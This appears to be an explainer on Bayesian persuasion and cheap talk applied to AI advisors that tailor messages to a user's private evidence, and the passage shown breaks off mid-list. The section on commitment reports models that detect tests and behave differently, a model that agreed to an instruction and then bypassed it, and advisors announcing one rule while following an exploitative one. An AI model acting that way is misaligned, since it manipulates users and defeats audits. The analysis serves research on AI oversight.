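# Advisors that know or predict a decision-maker's private evidence and tailor their messages to it

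## What the advisor knows, what the decision-maker knows, and who can see what

People who take advice usually know something that the advisor didn't tell them. Economists study this with sender-receiver games, in which an advisor (the "sender") knows more about a question and chooses what to say, and a decision-maker (the "receiver") hears the advice and acts. If the two want different things, the decision-maker can check the advice against her own information (her "private evidence"). That check weakens if the advisor can see, ask for or guess the evidence and tailor its messages to it. This now matters in practice because AI systems advise people while holding a lot of text by and about them.

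### A minister, a dam and a confidential report

Suppose a minister must approve or reject a dam. The state of the world is whether the dam is sound, which she does not know. She starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that it is sound, and she will approve if her estimate reaches 50 percent. This threshold reflects how she weighs a wrong approval against a wrong rejection. She asks an AI advisor that prefers approval, meaning only that its training or instructions push its messages toward approval.

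She also holds a confidential engineering report, which is unfavourable. Such reports are right 80 percent of the time, whether the dam is sound or unsound. The report is a signal, meaning an observation whose probability depends on the state. To update her belief by Bayes' rule, she multiplies her initial odds that the dam is sound by the ratio of the signal's probability if the dam is sound to its probability if it is unsound. Her odds start at 30 to 70. An unfavourable report has a 20 percent chance if the dam is sound and an 80 percent chance if it isn't, so her odds drop to 3 to 28, a belief of just under 10 percent that the dam is sound.

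The advisor's message is also a signal. The message "approve" raises a minister's belief that the dam is sound from 30 percent to 50 if she has no report and the message is about 2.3 times as likely when the dam is sound as when it is unsound. The same message raises the belief of a minister with the bad report only to 20 percent (assuming the advisor's information is separate from the report's), so she rejects the dam. To change her decision, "approve" would have to be more than nine times as likely for a sound dam. An advisor that knows about the report knows which of these two ratios its message needs.

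### Advice under a fixed rule

The effect of a message depends on the rule the advisor uses to choose it, and the two standard models differ over whether the decision-maker knows that rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), she knows it. The advisor commits to a rule before it learns the state, tells her the rule, and cannot depart from it afterwards.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and she convicts if that probability reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, he would get convictions 30 percent of the time. He does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then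 points to guilt 60 percent of the time. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief rises to exactly 50 percent and she convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and what the prosecutor designed the investigation to do. The only limit Bayes' rule places on him is that her beliefs must average out to her initial 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3).

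The sums are the same for the minister if she has no report. To handle a minister who has one, it helps to treat every message as a recommended action and ask whether she would follow it. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, call this condition obedience. A rule is obedient if, for each recommendation *a* and each piece of private evidence *t*, no other action *a′* would serve her better given what she now believes:

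Σ u(a,θ) σ(a|t,θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ) ≥ Σ u(a′,θ) σ(a|t,θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ)

Both sums run over the states θ. Here ψ is the starting probability of a state, π is the probability of her evidence in that state, σ is how often the advisor recommends *a*, and u is her payoff. Suppose the minister gains 1 from approving a sound dam, loses 1 from approving an unsound one, and gets 0 from rejecting. If the advisor always recommends approving sound dams, a minister with no report will follow the recommendations as long as the advisor recommends approving no more than 43 percent of unsound ones. If she has the unfavourable report, the limit falls to about 11 percent.

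Private evidence limits even an advisor that can see it, though not always. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a government that wants a firm to invest. The better the firm's own information, the fewer outcomes the government can bring about, and if the firm knows the state of the world, the government has no influence. But when the firm's information is right only 60 percent of the time, it would never change the firm's decision by itself, so the government can achieve everything it could with a firm that knew nothing.

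### Advice with no rule behind it

In the other standard model, cheap talk, messages are not binding and the advisor can send any of them without penalty. The advisor looks at the facts first and then says whatever suits it. The decision-maker does not learn the advisor's rule for choosing messages in advance. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that this rule appears only in the analysis of equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's. In the dam example, if some message led to approval, the advisor would send it every time, so the minister would learn nothing from it and would go on rejecting. The approval rate therefore falls from 60 percent with commitment to zero.

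Advice can still be informative when the advisor's and decision-maker's interests differ only slightly. Suppose the minister chooses the size of the dam on a scale from 0 to 1, the right size is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and the advisor always wants the dam bigger than that by an amount b, its bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the advisor reveals only which interval the right size lies in. For this case with squared-error losses, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible number of intervals as −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, and a bias of 0.12 allows two, with the cut at 0.26. In the two-interval case, the minister builds 0.13 after hearing "small" and 0.63 after hearing "large". An advisor that sees a true value of 0.26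 would like 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval remains and the advice conveys no information. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the advisor can reveal everything if the two sides' interests are identical, and that talk is worthless if their interests are directly opposed.

### Evidence, standards and habits

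An advisor that studies the minister might learn what evidence she holds, what her private preference is (including how much proof she demands), or how she reasons and whether she will check. These are easy to confuse from the outside. A minister who has no report and insists on 80 percent certainty needs exactly as strong a message as one who has the bad report and insists on 50 percent. Both turn down the same weak recommendation, so the advisor can't tell from the refusal which of them it is facing.

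Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the decision-maker's private evidence and her preferences in much the same way. In both cases the advisor doesn't know how she will act, and averages over the possibilities. The averages differ because her report depends on the dam's condition and her threshold doesn't. Unfavourable reports are more common when the dam really is unsound, which is when the advisor most needs to persuade her. An advisor unsure about the dam would also learn something about it from reading her report, but not from knowing her threshold.

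Checking matters because a well-designed rule can leave the decision-maker indifferent between her options, as the judge is between convicting and acquitting when she hears "guilty". Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that even a little further investigation at that point would make the judge better off. An advisor that knows the minister never calls a second engineer can leave her indifferent too, but if she might call one, it may have to give her stronger evidence. Both models also assume that the decision-maker applies Bayes' rule correctly. If she does, and knows the rule behind the advice, she cannot lose on average by listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

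### Four cases of access

How much the advisor can do with private evidence depends on how it gets at it.

| Case | What the advisor has to go on | The minister's report |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | The evidence itself | She pastes the report into the conversation |
| Asked for | Whatever she chooses to tell it | It asks her whether an engineer has reviewed the site |
| Hidden | Only the odds of each possible piece of evidence | It knows that ministers get such reports and how often the reports are right |
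| Unknown | Not even the odds | It has no idea what she may have read, or how reliable it was |

Bergemann and Morris analyse the seen, asked-for and hidden cases, and find that what the advisor can achieve shrinks or stays the same from each case to the next. If the advisor has to ask for the evidence, the decision-maker must have no reason to disobey its recommendation or to misreport her evidence, whether or not she would then follow the recommendation she gets. If the evidence is hidden and she won't discuss it, the advisor has to issue something like "approve unless your report is bad". This tells her what it would have recommended if her report had been different, which gives her more information for second-guessing it. In the unknown case, the advisor must first learn the odds. The algorithm in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) does this by experimenting over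 many rounds to find the points at which the decision-maker's choices flip, and then settles on a rule.

The seen case covers any advisor whose messages can depend on the evidence, and Bergemann and Morris stress that the advisor need not know what the evidence is. For example, a doctor can order a test whose result varies with the disease without knowing the diagnosis. A language model therefore falls under the seen case if its answer changes when the report is in its input, whether or not the model knows anything.

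### How an AI advisor comes by the evidence

The assistant can learn the minister's private evidence most directly from what she types. She may paste in the report, or reveal its contents by asking whether seepage under the east abutment is always fatal. Shared documents can reveal more, since an assistant with access to her files may find the report even if she asks nothing. Stored memory adds what she said in earlier conversations, including ones about other subjects. Her past choices are less direct evidence. A run of rejections after favourable advice suggests that she either has bad news or sets a high bar, but as described above, it is hard to tell which.

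An advisor can also infer something about a decision-maker from their writing style. In an experiment described in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate at which models indicated that they were being tested by 13 to 27 percent, even when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) described a real deployment. Here the models guessed who was writing. Inferring what that person has read is a further step, and how well models can do it needs to be measured.

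### Does a trained model count as committed?

A company trains a model and serves the same version to many people. Apart from some randomness, the model would give anyone who entered the same input the answer it gives the minister, and outsiders can collect thousands of its answers and compare them with how things turned out. This looks a lot like a rule fixed in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues still argue that cheap talk is the right model, because a language model answers after it has seen the facts and cannot bind itself to a rule that outsiders have verified.

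Their own experiment partly supports the comparison with commitment. They gave eight models the true value, a bias and a payoff rule, and asked each to write a message to a receiver. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias rather than a vague interval, and this rule was stable enough that anyone who had seen enough messages could learn it and subtract the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82 percent of the available information, compared with the 18 percent predicted in equilibrium. But the receiver was a statistical procedure already fitted to the models' messages, so vagueness would have lowered the advisor's payoff. The experiment doesn't show what models do when vagueness would benefit them.

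Learning a rule from experience also takes time. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who sees the truth after every round and estimates the rule from the record. The paper bounds how much the advisor loses because the receiver has to learn the rule instead of already knowing it. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds and grows as the receiver's beliefs get closer to the point where she would change her mind. The prosecutor's rule puts the judge exactly at that point, so an advisor with a rule of that kind has reason to be clearer than it would otherwise like, which helps the decision-maker.

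The rule also doesn't have to bind every time. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) let it bind with some probability, and the user can't tell when it does. In the dam example, with a minister who has no report, the advisor can still get its 60 percent approval rate if the rule binds at least four times in seven. It does this by making the rule stricter, to offset the occasions when it is free to say anything. If the rule binds less often than that, the advisor gets no approvals. Zhang and Li assume that the user can learn how far to trust such an advisor from a trusted record of past recommendations and true outcomes. They also assume that the advisor can't influence this record and that it comes from the same system the user will go on to use.

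Each of these assumptions can fail for real AI services. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can unilaterally alter or replace the model behind a name, which invalidates an earlier audit even though nothing in the audit shows this. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that customers may not get the model described in compliance documents. The record may also be unrepresentative, because a model that detects a test may act differently in it, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether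 or not they remark on the test.

Asking the advisor to state its rule doesn't solve the problem. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to open files one at a time. Under the default wording, none of them did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and bypassed it in all ten sessions.

True outcomes are also often unknown. For example, nobody finds out whether a rejected dam would have held. Users also have to pool what they know. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a long-lived advisor has reason to follow its announced rule only if earlier users can warn later ones. Otherwise it can announce a respectable rule but follow one that exploits users.

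Tailoring makes that pooling much harder. Other people's conversations show the minister how the model treats them, but she needs to know how it treats someone who holds her report. If the report is confidential, there may be no conversations with anyone else who holds it. She may therefore be unable to learn the part of the model's rule that applies to her, even if the model is perfectly consistent.

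An advisor with a good public record can still persuade. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), the advisor can't commit to a messaging rule, but its forecasts must pass a calibration test, so events it calls 70 percent likely have to happen about 70 percent of the time. It can pass this test and still gain everything that commitment would have given it. The prosecutor would pass, since half of the defendants he presents as 50 percent likely to be guilty are guilty.

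It seems best to treat commitment as a limiting case that real AI advisors approach to different degrees. This limit is useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an advisor gains at least as much with commitment as with any other form of communication, including cheap talk. Their proof assumes that the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule, so it gives no upper bound on what an advisor could gain from one who doesn't.

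## The same decision with the evidence seen and with it hidden

An advisor that can commit to a rule usually does better if it can see the decision-maker's evidence. An example shows how much better, and how much of that gain comes at her expense. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) describes a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor can leave her money in the bank ("stay") or withdraw it ("run"). Her payoff from staying is 0.9 if the bank is solvent and -1 if it is insolvent. Her payoff from running is 0 either way. The advisor is a regulator that wants her to stay whether or not the bank is solvent. It designs a stress test, tells her how the test works, and publishes the result.

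Suppose first that the depositor has no evidence of her own. She stays if she thinks the bank is solvent with probability at least 1/1.9, or about 0.526. Her initial probability is 0.5, so she runs if she hears nothing. The regulator's best test passes every solvent bank and nine in ten insolvent ones. Ten in nineteen of the banks that pass are solvent, which is exactly the depositor's threshold, so she stays after a pass. She runs only after a fail, which happens 5 percent of the time. Her average payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.45 × 1 = 0, the same as if she always ran, so the regulator gets the whole benefit of its information, as the prosecutor does with the judge.

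Now suppose she also gets a private signal, either good or bad news about the bank, which is right with probability q. Given the bank's state, the signal is independent of the test result.

### When the regulator sees the signal

Bergemann and Morris call this case omniscient persuasion. They say research on informed receivers had not focused on it, although it is sometimes the most natural case. For example, a regulator may know what depositors have learned from newspapers and public reports. The regulator may be unable to suppress that information, but it can tailor its own disclosures to what depositors already know.

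Take q = 0.7. Good news raises the depositor's belief that the bank is solvent to 0.7. That is enough for her to stay, so the regulator tells her nothing more. Bad news lowers her belief to 0.3, and she will run unless the regulator persuades her to stay. The regulator gives her a test that passes every solvent bank and 39 percent of insolvent ones (0.3 × 0.9 / 0.7), which leaves her just willing to stay after a pass. An insolvent bank therefore suffers a run only if the depositor gets bad news and the bank then fails the test, which has probability 0.7 × 0.614 = 0.43. Half of all banks are insolvent, so the overall probability of a run is 0.215.

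Bergemann and Morris's Proposition 1 gives the general condition. If ρ_B and ρ_G are the probabilities of a run on an insolvent and a solvent bank, and y is the gain from staying with a solvent one, the regulator can achieve only combinations that satisfy

ρ_B ≥ max{q(1 + y), 1} − y + yρ_G

The regulator does best by setting ρ_G to zero. With y = 0.9, ρ_B is then 1.9q − 0.9 when q is above 0.526. For a weaker signal, the 1 inside the brackets is the larger term, and ρ_B stays at 0.1, as if she had no signal. As with the firm in the previous section, evidence too weak to change her decision by itself leaves the advisor no worse off.

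Half the time the depositor gets good news and stays, for an average payoff of 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.33. The other half of the time she gets bad news, and the regulator's test leaves her no better off than if she ran. Her overall average payoff is 0.165, the same as she would get without a regulator by staying on good news and running on bad news.

So her evidence keeps all its value when the regulator sees it. But she gains nothing from the regulator's information, which would raise her payoff to 0.45 if she had all of it. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, shows that this holds more widely. In a yes-or-no decision where the advisor always wants a yes and its own information tells it what evidence the decision-maker has, the advisor's best rule gives the decision-maker the same expected payoff as silence would.

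The restriction to one yes-or-no decision matters. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), a person answers several yes-or-no questions and wants to get them right, while an AI advisor wants as many answers as possible to be yes. The advisor's best rule can leave the person better off than if she relied on her starting beliefs alone. The improvement can exceed a quarter when the answers are correlated, but it never exceeds a fixed factor.

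### When the regulator has to guess

Suppose the regulator knows q but can't see whether the depositor got good or bad news, so it has to publish the same test result in both cases. Asking her which she got wouldn't help. Bergemann and Morris show this in their 2019 survey for any problem with one decision-maker, two states and two actions. Their 2016 paper describes which outcomes the regulator can reach but gives no figures for the best one. The figures here come from the concave envelope, the geometric method that Kamenica and Gentzkow use for persuasion problems.

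The method starts from m, the probability of solvency that someone with no signal would assign after seeing the test result. At q = 0.7, good news multiplies the odds that the bank is solvent by 7/3, and bad news multiplies them by 3/7. The depositor needs final odds of at least 1 to 0.9, so she stays if m is at least 0.323 after good news or at least 0.722 after bad news. The regulator needs to know these two thresholds. An advisor could learn them by watching choices, as in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*.

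The probability that she stays depends on m. Below 0.323 it is zero. Between 0.323 and 0.722 she stays only if she has good news, which has probability 0.3 + 0.4m. From 0.722 upwards she always stays. The regulator can choose any test whose results produce beliefs that average to the starting 0.5. If a test produces two beliefs, the probability that she stays is the height, at 0.5, of the line joining the two corresponding points on the graph of this probability against m. The concave envelope at 0.5 is the greatest height the regulator can reach in this way.

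Only two lines are serious candidates:

- A pass-fail test joins m = 0 to m = 0.722. It passes every solvent bank and 39 percent of insolvent ones. Everyone stays after a pass and everyone runs after a fail. The probability of a run is 0.307.
- A soft test joins m = 0.323 to m = 0.722. Its top grade persuades everyone to stay. Its lower grade is mild enough that a depositor with good news still stays, and only one with bad news runs. The probability of a run is 0.317.

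When the regulator cannot see a depositor's signal, it chooses the same pass-fail test that it gives to a depositor with bad news when it can see her signal. The only difference is that a depositor with good news also sees the result.

The depositor benefits from that difference. About 9.2 percent of the time, the bank is insolvent, it fails the test, and she has misleading good news. A regulator that could see her signal would say nothing then, and she would lose 1. When the regulator can't see her signal, she learns of the fail, runs, and avoids that loss. This raises her average payoff by 0.092, from 0.165 to 0.257. Economists call this kind of gain an information rent, because she gets it only when the advisor can't see what she knows. The gain comes from the regulator's information. The regulator has to be frank enough to persuade a depositor with bad news, and it can't tell her apart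 from one with good news, so it has to be equally frank with both.

The table gives the results of the same calculation for other values of q.

| Probability that the signal is right (q) | Run probability, signal seen | Run probability, signal hidden | Depositor's payoff, signal seen | Depositor's payoff, signal hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 0.096 | 0.167 | 0.046 | 0.117 |
| 0.7 | 0.215 | 0.307 | 0.165 | 0.257 |
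| Just under 0.715 | 0.229 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.271 |
| Just over 0.715 | 0.229 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 0.825 | 0.334 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| 1 (she knows the state) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Up to 0.715, the regulator loses exactly what the depositor gains from hiding her signal. In this range she never runs from a solvent bank, whether her signal is seen or hidden, so all the extra runs when it is hidden are on insolvent banks. Each extra run saves her 1 and is a loss of one run for the regulator.

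### Why hiding stops paying above 0.715

As the signal gets more accurate, depositors who receive bad news become harder to persuade, and those who receive good news become easier. Eventually the regulator does better by trying less hard to keep the depositors who received bad news.

Kolotilin describes this kind of choice as a budget problem. A message is convincing only if the advisor sends it often enough when the facts are good, and the supply of good facts is limited. The advisor therefore compares how much agreement each message yields per unit of good facts. In the bank example, a message just strong enough to convince a depositor with bad news yields 1 + 0.9(1 − q)/q, and one just strong enough to convince a depositor with good news yields 1.9q. At q = 0.7 these are 1.39 and 1.33, so the stronger message yields more. They are equal at q ≈ 0.715, and above that the regulator switches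 from the pass-fail test to the soft one.

At q = 0.825, the soft test gives its top grade to 80 percent of solvent banks and 15 percent of insolvent ones. After the top grade, a depositor with good news would stay anyway, and one with bad news is indifferent between staying and running. After the lower grade, a depositor with bad news would run anyway, and one with good news is indifferent. So following her own signal is optimal whatever the grade. The test may change what she does, but it doesn't raise her payoff, which is 0.284, the same as if the regulator could see her signal or didn't exist.

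The regulator still does worse than if it could see the signal, since the run probability is 0.367 instead of 0.334, but the depositor does not gain what the regulator loses. When the signal is hidden, a depositor with bad news sometimes runs from a solvent bank that got the lower grade. This happens 1.7 percent of the time and lowers her payoff by 0.9 each time. She also runs from insolvent banks more often, by 1.6 percentage points, which raises her payoff by 1 each time. The two effects cancel for her, but the regulator wants to avoid both kinds of run.

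The switch means a depositor can be worse off with better evidence. If the accuracy of her hidden signal rises from just under 71.5 percent to just over it, her payoff drops from 0.271 to 0.179. Her signal must be right about 81 percent of the time before her payoff returns to 0.271. The drop happens because the regulator knows how accurate the signal is and designs the test accordingly.

Kolotilin found the same effect in an example where a school chooses how to grade a student who has a 20 percent chance of being good. An employer sees the grade, interviews the student, and hires if the chance that the student is good is then at least 50 percent. The employer gains 1 from hiring a good student and loses 1 from hiring a bad one. When the interview is right less than about 71 percent of the time, the school makes its top grade strong enough to convince even an employer whose interview went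 badly. Above that point, the school makes the grade just strong enough to convince an employer whose interview went well, and the employer's expected payoff drops from about 0.12 to zero. As the interview improves further, up to 80 percent accuracy, the school places more students because good interviews become more convincing. Kolotilin suggests that employers may benefit from unreliable job interviews, since they give schools a reason to publish more informative grades.

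In the minister's dam example, with the same odds and payoffs as before, a report that is right 80 percent of the time gives her a payoff of 0.10, whether she has no advisor, an advisor that sees the report, or one that knows only how accurate it is. She approves the dam 50 percent of the time if the advisor sees the report and 43 percent if it doesn't. If the report were right only 70 percent of the time, her payoff would be zero with no advisor or with one that saw the report. With an advisor that knew the report's accuracy but couldn't see it, her payoff would be 0.17, more than she gets with the more accurate report.

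Kolotilin proves that, under assumptions these examples meet, private evidence of any accuracy still leaves the decision-maker at least as well off as she would be with none. The reversals occur only between two intermediate levels of accuracy.

### Who receives the information rent

In the bank example at q = 0.7, depositors with good news get the whole rent. The test is designed for those with bad news and leaves them indifferent.

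In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, Guo and Shmaya (2019) find the same pattern when quality can take any value in a range. In their model, an advisor always wants a project accepted, and the decision-maker's evidence makes her more or less optimistic about its quality. The most pessimistic decision-maker gets a payoff of zero, and more optimistic ones get a positive payoff. One of their motivating examples is a lobbyist who funds studies and helps design them, facing a policymaker who also runs an internal investigation.

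The worked example is an online platform that promotes a product. The product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the customer gains the quality minus 0.75 if he buys. If he has no evidence, the platform tells him only whether the quality is above 0.5, and he gains nothing on average. If he instead has private evidence that makes him optimistic with a probability equal to the quality, the platform recommends products in a band around 0.75 strongly enough that every customer buys. It groups the very best products with some clearly bad ones, and only optimistic customers buy from that group. The best products can go into this group because the customer's own evidence about them is likely to be good, so he will probably buy them anyway.

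The depositor's complete loss of the rent above 0.715 is specific to the bank example. Guo and Shmaya show that once the decision-maker's evidence is accurate enough, the advisor stops treating optimists and pessimists alike, much as the regulator switches to the soft test. But in this example the optimistic customer still gains from the platform's information. From his evidence alone, he would expect a quality of two thirds, so he wouldn't buy and would get nothing. With the platform's information, he profits on average from the products in the middle band.

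In all of these examples the decision-maker is at least as well off if her evidence is hidden. When the advisor sees her evidence, she does exactly as well as she would with the evidence alone. When the advisor doesn't see it, she can still ignore the message and act on her evidence, so she can't do worse than that. Hiding a bias doesn't give her the same protection, because she still acts on the bias. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) shows that it can help or hurt her when she misjudges the probabilities and the advisor may not know by how much. The advisor can't tailor its message precisely to the point where she changes her mind, which can help her, but a badly tailored message may also push her into a choice that is wrong for her.

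### What better evidence does to an advisor that can see it

The hidden case is irregular, but in the seen case the investment example's pattern of better evidence leaving the advisor with fewer outcomes to choose from holds as a general rule. One source of evidence is better than another, in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, if you can reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. For example, if a signal is right 70 percent of the time, reversing it at random in about 31 percent of cases gives a signal that is right 57.5 percent of the time. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because neither is a noisy version of the other.

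To see why the rule holds, suppose the depositor has the weaker signal. A regulator that sees her signal and knows the state of the bank can send her the additional information that brings her up to the stronger signal. It can then do whatever it would have done if she had started with the stronger signal, so it can reach every outcome that it could have reached in that case. The reverse doesn't hold, because the regulator can't make her forget what she knows.

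Bergemann and Morris state that the set of outcomes achievable by an advisor who sees the decision-maker's evidence shrinks or stays the same in every decision problem if and only if that evidence becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) extends this result to several decision-makers. *Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) gives a related result for yes-or-no decisions, where the advisor's payoff falls as public information becomes more precise and rises as the advisor's own information becomes more precise.

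In their 2019 survey, Bergemann and Morris list the assumptions behind this kind of analysis. The advisor can commit to any rule for giving out information, there is only one advisor, using information costs the decision-maker nothing, and everything happens once. The decision-maker also has to apply Bayes' rule. The argument above relies most on the advisor being able to supply whatever evidence she lacks, which requires messages that can depend on everything the better evidence would have revealed.

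A real advisor may not be able to do this. An AI system that has read every document about the dam still can't reproduce the results of a new borehole. According to the survey, better evidence lets the decision-maker match her action to the facts more closely, which makes new outcomes possible, but it also gives her more grounds for refusing a recommendation, which rules some outcomes out. Only the second effect remains when the advisor could have supplied the evidence itself. If it couldn't, the advisor may gain from the minister's better evidence. For example, a favourable borehole result may persuade her to approve a dam when nothing in the advisor's documents could have.

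The rule also requires the advisor to see the evidence. Kolotilin points out that when the evidence is hidden, making the depositor's signal more accurate is sure to hurt the regulator in a bank example like this one only if the signal is equally reliable for solvent and insolvent banks. Otherwise, the regulator may do better when the depositor is better informed.

Suppose good news comes for 87 percent of solvent banks and 80 percent of insolvent ones. Good news raises the depositor's belief that the bank is solvent to 0.52, just short of what she needs to stay, and bad news lowers it to 0.4. The regulator's best test leads to a run 17.7 percent of the time. If the signal is more informative, with good news for 97.5 percent of solvent banks and 90 percent of insolvent ones, good news still raises her belief to 0.52, but bad news lowers it to 0.2. The run probability falls to 7.4 percent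 because the regulator's test is designed to persuade only depositors with good news in both cases, and more depositors now have it. A regulator that could see the signal would reduce the run probability to 5 percent in both cases.

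## When the advisor has to ask what the decision-maker knows or wants

An advisor that can't see what the decision-maker knows or wants can ask her and tailor its information to her answer. But she may foresee how it will use her answer and distort what she says. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) works out when asking still benefits the advisor.

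In the dam example, suppose the dam's quality ω and the minister's standard r are both between 0 and 1. She gains ω − r if she approves and 0 if she rejects, so she approves when the quality she expects is above r. The advisor knows how common each standard is but not which one she has. Her standard is a private preference and carries no information about the dam. The advisor wants approval and may also put some weight on her gain.

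The advisor can commit to either an experiment or a persuasion mechanism. In an experiment, the messages don't depend on what the decision-maker says about herself. In a persuasion mechanism, the advisor first asks for her standard, and the message can depend on her answer. Letting her choose from a menu of reports is also a persuasion mechanism, because her choice serves as her answer.

### Why she would lie

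Suppose the quality and the minister's standard, r, are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the advisor cares only about approval. If the advisor knows r, it tells the minister only whether the quality is above 2r − 1. The average quality above that point is r, so she is just willing to approve when she hears that the quality is above it. A minister with a standard of 0.8 hears whether the quality is above 0.6, approves 40 percent of the time and gains nothing on average. Ministers with standards below 0.5 approve without hearing anything. Across all standards, the advisor gets approval three quarters of the time, and the average benefit to ministers is 1/8, the same as with no advisor.

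Now suppose the advisor has to ask the minister for her standard, and believes her answer. A minister with a standard of 0.8 should claim 0.9, because the advisor will then tell her whether the quality is above 0.8, which is what she wants to know. Every other minister can likewise claim a standard halfway between her real one and 1, so they all decide as if they knew the quality. The chance of approval falls to one half, and the average benefit rises to 1/6, the most that any information could give them.

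### Why asking gains nothing in this model

To get truthful answers, the advisor has to make them worth giving. Let q(r̂) be the probability that it recommends approval to someone who answers r̂, and let p(r̂) be the expected quality, counting only the cases where it recommends approval. A minister with standard r who answers r̂ and follows the recommendation gets p(r̂) − q(r̂)r. Plotted against r, each possible answer is a straight line with slope −q(r̂), and she picks whichever line is highest at her own standard. Kolotilin and colleagues show that she will answer truthfully and follow the recommendation if and only if three conditions hold, where U(r) is her benefit:

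- q(r) never rises as r rises.
- U(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ q(s) ds.
- U(0) = E[ω], the average quality.

The second condition gives the benefit each minister must get to answer honestly. A slightly less demanding minister could always give the more demanding one's answer, so she must get a larger benefit, and the difference between their benefits grows at the rate q. The third condition holds because a minister with a standard of zero always approves.

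Her benefit also has a floor and a ceiling. She can ignore the advisor, and she can't do better than if she knew the quality:

max{E[ω] − r, 0} ≤ U(r) ≤ ∫ᵣ¹ (ω − r) dF(ω)

Here F is the distribution of quality. U must also be convex, meaning that its slope never falls, because it follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines. The main theorem is that the advisor can produce any convex U between the floor and the ceiling with an experiment, without asking the decision-maker anything.

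The proof builds the experiment from any such U. The slope of U never falls, starts no lower than −1 and ends at 0, so H(r) = 1 + U′(r) behaves like a cumulative probability distribution. The ceiling on U guarantees that H has the same average as the true quality and is no more spread out. By a theorem of Blackwell's, some experiment then leaves people with estimates of the quality that follow H. Under this experiment, a minister with standard r approves when her estimate is above r. The probability of this is 1 − H(r) = −U′(r), which equals q(r) by the second condition. So at every standard she approves as often, and benefits as much, as she did when the advisor asked. The advisor's payoff depends only on those two quantities, so the advisor gains nothing by asking.

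This is easy to check in the uniform example. A message that leaves ministers expecting a quality of m wins over a share m of them, and the values of m must average one half, so approval is one half under every experiment. It would be three quarters if the advisor knew the standard. Ministers' average benefit ranges from 1/8 to 1/6 depending on the experiment. They may get little, because the advisor does equally well with every experiment and may as well say nothing.

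The advisor is no longer indifferent when some standards are more common than others. If demanding ministers are more common, with density 2r, its best experiment reveals the quality exactly. It then gets approval a third of the time, and the ministers' average benefit is 1/12. If it knew each minister's standard, it would get approval 58 percent of the time, and their average benefit would be only 1/24. If undemanding ministers are more common, with density 2(1 − r), the advisor stays silent. For bell-shaped densities and many others, Kolotilin and colleagues show that the advisor should reveal low qualities exactly and lump together everything above a cutoff. The cutoff rises, and the advisor reveals more, if ministers become more reluctant or the advisor gives their benefit more weight.

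They apply this to a government that decides which news outlets to permit. The government does best by banning the outlets most ready to criticise it. Limiting each reader to one outlet of their choice would not help it further, even though readers would then sort themselves by their politics.

### When there are more than two options

The theorem requires a yes-or-no decision. Kolotilin and colleagues show in their *Supplement to “Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver”* (2017) that with a third option, the advisor can gain by asking even if everyone answers in her own interest. Here is a version of their example with numbers.

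The minister can now choose between no dam, a small dam and a large dam. The quality of the site, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A keen minister gains ω − 0.4 from a small dam and a further ω − 0.7 from making it large. A cautious minister gains ω − 0.5 and a further ω − 0.8. The two kinds are equally common, and the advisor cares only about getting a large dam built. With a single report, the advisor does best by disclosing only whether ω is above 0.6. The average quality above that point is 0.8, which is just enough for the cautious minister to build a large dam, so both kinds build one whenever ω is above 0.6, which is 40 percent of the time.

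If the advisor asks which kind she is, it can offer two reports:

- The cautious report says whether the quality is below 0.56, between 0.56 and 0.6, or above 0.6.
- The keen report says whether the quality is above 0.56, between 0.4 and 0.5, or neither.

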